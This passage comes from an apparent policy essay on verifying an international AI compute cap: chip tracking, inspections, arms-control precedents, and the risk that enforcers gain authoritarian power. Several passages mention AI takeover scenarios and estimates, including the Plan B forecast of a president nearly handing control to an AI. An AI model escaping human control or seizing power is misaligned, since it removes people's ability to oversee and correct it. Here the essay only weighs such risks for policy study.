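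Until then, human inspectors can do much of the checking. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of computer use. This needs no new technology, but it would reveal trade secrets to a rival. The article's answer is that such secrets already leak through departing staff, hackers and spies. That is a reasonable answer for a company, but less so for a military laboratory, where records of computer use might reveal which foreign networks an agency had broken into.

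If nothing gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret project needs staff as well as chips, and some of the staff may object to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing they had disappeared from public work.

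Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, but this would also make it harder for the researcher to say anything that might embarrass that government. Whistleblowers could report violations confidentially without going through their own government. Other member countries would offer them and their families asylum, and punishing them would break the agreement.

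These promises would matter most for people working on classified projects, who could otherwise face prison for espionage. But a government willing to train a forbidden model in secret might also be willing to arrest anyone who reported it, and asylum helps only those who can leave the country.

The table compares the main methods. The ratings come from Ansari where available, and otherwise from the sources already discussed.

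| Method | Does it need the suspected government's help? | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, for chips made or held at home | Needs engineering work |
| Satellite images | No | Usable for sites with about 10,000 H100s or more |
| Electricity data | Yes | Usable for rough detection |
| Physical inspection | Yes | Ready |
| Automated recognition of training | Yes | Ready where the operator cooperates |
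| Hashes of network traffic | Yes | Design only |
| Meters and training records on chips | Yes, to install and protect them | Needs research |
| Interviews | Yes | Ready |
| Whistleblowers | No, but it can punish them | Ready |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful, because access to a site can often replace the missing technology. This is true of company data centres, which can admit inspectors now. But Ansari's conclusion holds for classified sites, where governments are least likely to admit inspectors and the missing technology therefore matters most.

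### What arms control has managed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 doesn't provide for routine inspections. After joining it, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites could photograph the institutes but couldn't show what the scientists inside were growing. It would be similarly hard to tell from satellite images whether a data centre was forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model.

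The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 28 years, to 2025, even after investigators concluded in 2017 that Syria, a member, had used sarin. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The 20 inspections a year that MIRI proposes could easily never happen. Routine visits have achieved more, with inspectors verifying the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members declared.

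The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies heavily on routine checks. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But after the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear activities.

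Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that AI inspectors would lack. They can wipe uranium particles from a wall long after the work has stopped, whereas a finished training run leaves mostly files. Nuclear programmes also tend to be slow. North Korea refused a special inspection in early 1993 and tested its first bomb 13 years later. A government with 32,500 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and diplomats might need longer than that to agree on a visit.

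The IAEA is also a poor precedent for inspecting the great powers, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states don't have to open their weapons programmes to it. Barnett points instead to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. New START, the last of them, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which were covered to hide their design. This precedent is encouraging, but missile silos are much easier to find than a few hundred chips.

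### Whether classified sites could be exempt

Barnett warns that governments may keep large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to include them in any tracking. Suppose production and import records show a country has a million H100s. Inspectors count 950,000, and the government says the other 50,000 are at classified sites it won't open. Those chips could complete a 10²⁶ run in 59 days, or a 10²⁴ run in 14 hours. Even if inspectors checked every other chip perfectly, they still wouldn't know whether the government was keeping to the cap.

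Exempting a government from inspection would therefore have much the same effect as exempting it from the cap. It would also make companies harder to check, because the government could explain any gap in the register by saying that the missing chips were being used for secret work.

A small quota of uninspected chips would do less damage. If each country could keep 100 H100s away from inspectors, those chips would take about 290 days to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Most armed forces would want more chips than that, though even 100 is arguably too many under that cap. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a quota of 5,000 chips would be more reasonable, since they would take about 19 months to reach it. Under either cap, other countries would still need production records good enough to be confident that no more chips were hidden.

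Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection to power a submarine, as long as it doesn't use the material in a weapon. No country had used this provision by 2025, but Brazil and Australia had begun discussing arrangements for their planned submarines. Critics fear that another country could use the provision to divert uranium to a bomb.

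The MIRI draft covers classified sites but allows lighter inspection there, with more automated equipment and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might see this as unfair. Lighter inspection also depends on automated methods that mostly aren't ready.

Inspectors could check some sites without going inside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories in each other's countries and examined large vehicles as they left. AI inspectors could similarly measure the electricity going into a secret building. At Parshall's rate, a site that draws 100 kilowatts can't run more than about 60 H100s, so inspectors could rule out a large training run there if they were sure they had found all of the site's power supplies.

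This wouldn't help with an intelligence agency's data centre that draws tens of megawatts for legitimate reasons. Inspectors would need to see inside it or use something like the hashing device. So secure inspection could probably make an exemption unnecessary for small sites now, and perhaps for large ones in several years. Until then, a government that refused to admit inspectors to a large site could not convincingly show that it was complying.

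### How delay makes checking harder

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how easily they could undo each one. Four are reversible, including a government's refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to many owners and better methods for distributed training. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including improvements in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

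If a government turns inspectors away in 2027 but lets them in in 2030, they could therefore be much less likely to succeed. By then there might be many more chips in unknown places, and a forbidden training run might need far fewer chips. Governments that expected a ban might also have stockpiled chips before it began.

If somebody had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch inference as well as training, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

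Barnett doesn't predict when any of this will become irreversible, and he thinks governments may not know until afterwards, so he argues for acting early. The same argument could justify almost any precaution at any time, so it matters how burdensome the precautions are. His are fairly modest, and none would stop anyone from training a model. He wants governments to track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and tell each other where their large data centres are.

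Ansari fears that chipmaking may spread to more countries before meters on chips are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is unlikely in the coming years, and Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Chips already sold are therefore the more pressing problem, especially smuggled ones, which may have no sales records for an inspector to follow.

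## Whether enforcing a cap would itself concentrate power

The surest way to enforce a compute cap is to know where the chips are, and anyone who knows that is well placed to decide who may use them. If AI becomes as important as supporters of a cap expect, the enforcers would hold much of the power that the cap was meant to prevent anyone from having.

### Why controls on chips could be dangerous

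One critic, an expert on AI computation who advised the US government on chip export controls, thinks that whether slowing AI makes disaster less likely depends on how governments do it, and that people who want to slow AI often overlook this. Controls strict enough to work would have to be intrusive, and computing power is very valuable, so whoever ran the controls would gain great power. Somebody could use that power to make an authoritarian society permanent. The critic thinks this could be worse than extinction, since it might mean vast suffering, and expects such measures to create more risk than they prevent.

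The controls would almost certainly create power. The claim that a powerful inspectorate would lead to a permanent dictatorship is a judgement, and there is little history to test it against. International nuclear inspectors have worked for more than sixty years without seizing political power.

The critic replies that uranium is easier to monitor without intruding on people's privacy. Large amounts of it have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the reactors and enrichment plants without asking what people do with the electricity. AI chips can run almost anything, so enforcing a rule about what they may run requires somebody to look at what they are running. The critic spent months searching for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

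This objection is much stronger against a low cap than a high one. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to account for nearly all the chip time in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, while those enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ could mostly leave it alone. A cap with a large safety margin therefore reduces privacy more. The loss of privacy also grows as training methods improve. Scott Alexander, who supports chip controls, concedes on Astral Codex Ten that completely stopping the improvement of chips and algorithms could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

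The critic also thinks this is a bad time to create such powers, because democracy is in decline and politicians are more likely to abuse them. The V-Dem Institute has documented the decline, counting 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. But a leader who is dismantling democratic checks could also take over an AI company that wasn't subject to a cap, so the decline makes it more dangerous both to create these powers and to leave companies uncapped.

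Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A, the US-China slowdown proposed by the AI Futures Project, would create a world government, which some people say is the only way to enforce a cap. Rodriguez and Cox explain that under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify what they are doing.

### How much extra risk would be acceptable

Whether a cap is worth its dangers depends partly on how bad permanent authoritarian rule would be compared with the catastrophe the cap is meant to prevent. If *v* is the ratio between the two, the cap is worthwhile when

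fall in the risk of catastrophe > *v* × rise in the risk of permanent authoritarian rule

Suppose the cap would halve the risk of catastrophe. The table shows how many percentage points the cap could add to the risk of permanent authoritarian rule before it did more harm than good.

| Risk of catastrophe without a cap | If authoritarian rule is half as bad | If it is equally bad | If it is twice as bad |
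|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

Yoshua Bengio's estimate of the danger belongs in the middle row and Irving's in the bottom one. Someone who accepts either estimate can tolerate a fairly dangerous inspectorate, but someone whose estimate falls in the top row should reject almost any cap that gives officials much power.

Much of the public argument over Plan A follows this pattern. Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), noticed that most of the people who call compute controls authoritarian doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. One of them, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam, thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could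 improve very quickly, escape control and turn against people.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is unsure which side is right about the technology. He suggests agreeing now on events that would justify considering a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Each side could accept the deal because it expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to it, since AI developers have already crossed several supposed red lines.

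### What Plan A would register, inspect and monitor

Plan A is a good case for testing the objection, because its authors wanted to avoid a dictatorship as well as an AI takeover. Alexander lists its rules for chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy AI chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
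- Data centres register, accept inspections and show that they can withstand cyberattacks.
- Data centres that train models publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they say they are.
- Chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes rules that first require companies to declare their chips if they have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, governments account for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That is 175 times the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft, so inspectors would visit far fewer businesses. Rodriguez and Cox report that the monitoring hardware would add only 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

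Phones and laptops would stay outside the system at first. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on track to roughly double, governments might limit it through tradable permits or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander says buyers would face a tax at worst and would never need a licence.

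From 2030 the plan also bans new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody would search computers for old ones. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, though he suspects companies may stop giving models away anyway if training one comes to cost $10 billion. The plan's requirement to publish research is meant to make up for the ban. The authors expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035.

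The ban and the publication rule are separate, which is a serious weakness. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban, which concentrates power, without the publication rule that would spread it. Publishing research also wouldn't help a citizen who wanted to use AI without a company or government watching.

### How much governments could read

Hamamoto describes Plan A's principle as making research visible while keeping inference private. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that inference would stay private. Under the plan, nearly all AI would run in monitored data centres, where optical taps would give governments the traffic as readable text. If companies, political campaigns and engineers all relied on AI, those governments could read most of what mattered in society.

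Under the plan's protection, called zero data retention, the company keeps no record of what users ask or what the model answers. The critic says full protection would cover only fairly weak models running on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a partial, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion with no protection. At those limits, one chip in a million would offer full protection and about one in a thousand would offer partial protection.

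Even the small private allocation could answer a lot of ordinary questions. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token. If 100,000 H100s ran it at 40% of their rated speed, they would produce

(100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400) / (7.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹³ tokens a day

That is about 5,600 tokens for everyone on Earth, or five or six long answers each, though real systems are often less efficient. People could probably ask about their health in private. But a newspaper using AI agents to investigate the government would need far more computing power and a much better model, and the plan would give it little or no full protection.

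A promise not to keep records also doesn't stop anyone from reading a conversation as it happens. The critic complains that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States and China from leaving the deal, but almost none to make them respect the privacy rules. A reader went further and argued that every plan to share power has a nearly identical version in which the people running it keep the power. China has no obvious reason to prefer Plan A to the same plan without the privacy rules.

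One of Plan A's authors replied that the other realistic paths would be worse for surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The author thought that only a complete shutdown could plausibly be less worrying. The author also said that the plan would still work with much more private inference and without the ban on open-weight models. This concession is useful because it means a government could drop the most intrusive parts without giving up the slowdown.

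Other readers disagreed about how much would change. One pointed out that the US government could already spy on conversations with models on large companies' servers, and that AI companies in several countries might compete to offer better privacy. Another answered that officials now need a good reason to demand a company's records, and would have to lie to get them without one, whereas a tap would give them direct access. I think the rest of the plan supports the second reader, since its inspectors would always be on site.

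### Medicines, chip exports and existing powers

Alexander compares chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients face paperwork and occasional shortages, but nobody would call the result a dystopia, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

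The medicine rules are good evidence that a government can track a product closely without controlling everyone's life. Alexander's percentiles are guesses, though, and a chip expert he consulted expected a bigger jump, from the 20th to the 95th. The comparison is also weak evidence of what officials could do with the power, because a regulator with access to every Xanax prescription couldn't use Xanax to plan a coup, as officials might use AI. Alexander himself mentions the less comforting case of cocaine, where the ban led to police raids without warning and street searches because people kept trying to evade it.

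Alexander's other, closer precedent is the set of rules the Trump administration imposed in January 2026 on sales of certain AI chips to China. Chipmakers must check their customers' identities, certify physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Alexander says hardly anyone who calls Plan A dystopian objected. The precedent shows that governments will adopt such rules and that companies can operate under them. But the rules cover exports, and they don't let officials see what American customers run.

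Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A's checks can detect a country that breaks the deal but do little to prevent a government from abusing its new powers. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that US presidents already have these powers. They can commandeer a company through the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, and the government can already see into data centres. Taps would let foreign governments and the public see some of what the US government can see now.

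Recent events partly support this. The government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable this year and let it return only after the company added safeguards. But existing powers are harder to use than a permanent system of inspection. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, it had to defend the decision in two courts and lost in one. A reader argued similarly that nationalising a laboratory would lose a president political support and might fail in court. One of the plan's authors later accepted that greater government involvement would be a real disadvantage if it predictably went badly.

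### Whether an unrestricted race would be worse

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their treaty but think the present race is more likely to end in permanent authoritarian rule. They cite as evidence that a handful of companies train the strongest models and that governments can put pressure on all of them. They judge that one of these companies, perhaps with a government partner, would soon build superintelligence and that the company's leaders could use it to rule.

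MIRI's researchers can't rely very heavily on this answer, because they think nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods. For people who share their view, the danger of extinction is the main reason for a cap. Fear of dictatorship matters more to people who expect developers to keep control.

Their draft also concentrates power in different places from Plan A, mainly through its restrictions on research and its interviews with scientists. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement proposed something similar, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading their ideas. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another reader asked what would happen if researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence while American and Chinese officials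 were in each other's laboratories. Both governments would then know a method that the public didn't, and either could use it in secret.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes the danger of concentrated power seriously but still favours being able to slow down. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that if making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than building it, a civilisation that can't wait will be destroyed. In his view, critics who accept that this might happen but oppose all restraint are in effect planning to die if it does.

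Carlsmith is most confident about "building the brakes", or creating the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Using the brakes is harder. In a simple halt, inspectors only have to say no. If governments also want to study safety and approve new models during the slowdown, they need institutions that can evaluate those models, and they would probably have to share algorithms and other secrets. Carlsmith worries that this would centralize AI development, and that a badly designed slowdown would give authoritarian governments an advantage.

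Carlsmith's argument that safety takes time is logically sound, but it doesn't establish how much time is needed or whether governments would use it well. Building the ability to enforce a cap is easier to defend, because a chip register and tested inspection equipment would give officials much less power than a standing system that approved every large training run. These tools would still give officials more power than they have today, and the next government would inherit that power.

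### Enforcers who exempt themselves

Exempting governments from the cap makes nearly all these problems worse. The officials who enforce the cap could forbid everyone else to train large models while continuing to train their own.

Buterin distinguishes between a pause button that stops computing for everybody, including whoever presses it, and one that lets a few powerful actors shut out people they dislike while exempting themselves. He thinks Plan A's button is mostly the first kind and praises it for that, but an exemption for those who control it would turn it into the second kind.

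Under Plan A, a country that stopped a rival's project would lose its own new data centres too, which gives it a good reason to act only when the danger is serious. If its own data centres were exempt, it would lose nothing by stopping the rival. It could then act on a 1% risk, or just because the rival was catching up.

The exempt government would also learn from the developers it regulated. Under the MIRI draft, developers show inspectors their code and data before starting a medium-sized run. A regulator with no laboratory of its own can use these only to approve or refuse the run. But if another part of the government were training a model in a run a hundred times larger, the regulator could pass the best ideas to that project and then refuse the developer's run.

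The need to catch cheats is the best reason to let the inspectorate that enforces a cap also run the strongest AI, but it isn't a very good one, because inspectors mostly need access to buildings, sales records and electricity data. Many existing models are already capable enough to help search those records and data. If inspectors did need a stronger model, a separate body could run it and keep it away from soldiers and spies.

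The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative, Plan B, which resembles exempting a government from the rules it enforces on others. According to Hamamoto, the president merges the major American laboratories into one project under presidential control and offers its AI to countries that follow American rules. Those countries ask how they can check that the United States is following the rules too, but get no satisfactory answer because it won't admit foreign inspectors. Meanwhile the United States sabotages China's programme, and by 2031 the president is close to choosing between war and handing control to the AI.

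Five of the project's authors gave Plan B an 8 to 15% chance of happening, compared with 3 to 15% for Plan A. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimated how each plan would turn out. I calculated the last column by dividing the third by the second.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of a great future if there is no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 72% | 42% | 58% |
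| Plan B, with physical or cyber sabotage | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| An unrestricted race | 25% | 10% | 40% |

Lifland isn't at all confident in the exact figures, and a future could fall short of great without being a dictatorship. Still, most of Plan A's advantage over Plan B comes from a lower risk of AI takeover. Even with inspections and published research, Lifland thinks that if people kept control of AI, they would fail to build a great future about 40% of the time.

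### Safeguards and who could remove them

A cap could come with limits on its enforcers, but somebody would have the power to remove each of them.

| Safeguard | What it would do | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Let inspectors look only for large training runs | A legislature, or agency lawyers with a new interpretation |
| Courts | Let companies and citizens challenge orders | Leaders who choose the judges or limit what cases they hear |
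| Several inspecting states | Make secret training harder to hide | The states themselves, by leaving or making a private deal |
| Published records | Let outsiders see which runs officials allowed and why | Officials who can classify information |
| Expiry date | Force a new decision after a fixed time | Legislators who renew the powers without much scrutiny |

Several safeguards can fail at once, as they did when the US government collected Americans' phone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that this could cover nearly all Americans' phone records, and the National Security Agency collected them in bulk. Judges had approved the programme, the law looked narrow, and Congress kept extending its expiry date. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Two years later an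 appeals court held that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended bulk collection as the section was due to expire.

The court and the expiry date helped only after the public knew what was happening, so published records deserve more weight than the other safeguards. Inspectors could publish every approval and refusal, with reasons, and delay the details that might reveal a military secret. Plan A handles publication well for research, but publishing an algorithm doesn't reveal whether an official has been reading a journalist's conversations. Detecting that would require a separate log of every use of the taps, open to people outside the government.

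Inspection by several states protects countries from one another more than it protects citizens from their own governments. China would want to know if the Pentagon was secretly training a large model, but it would have little reason to object if the US government read Americans' conversations, especially if China was reading its own citizens' conversations in the same way. Courts would also protect citizens unevenly, since Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

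If the whole agreement expires, the AI race may start again with more chips and better methods. Legislators could instead keep the cap in force for many years but make the most intrusive powers, such as reading network traffic, expire every year or two unless a large majority renewed them. They could also require inspectors to delete the data they had collected. Equipment that showed inspectors only hashes would be better still because it would give them less information to abuse, but nobody has built it yet.

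A government exempt from the cap could weaken most of these protections by itself. It could classify its own training records, keep foreign inspectors out and tell judges that the evidence was secret. Legislators could still refuse to renew its powers, but they might know very little about the programme they were voting on.
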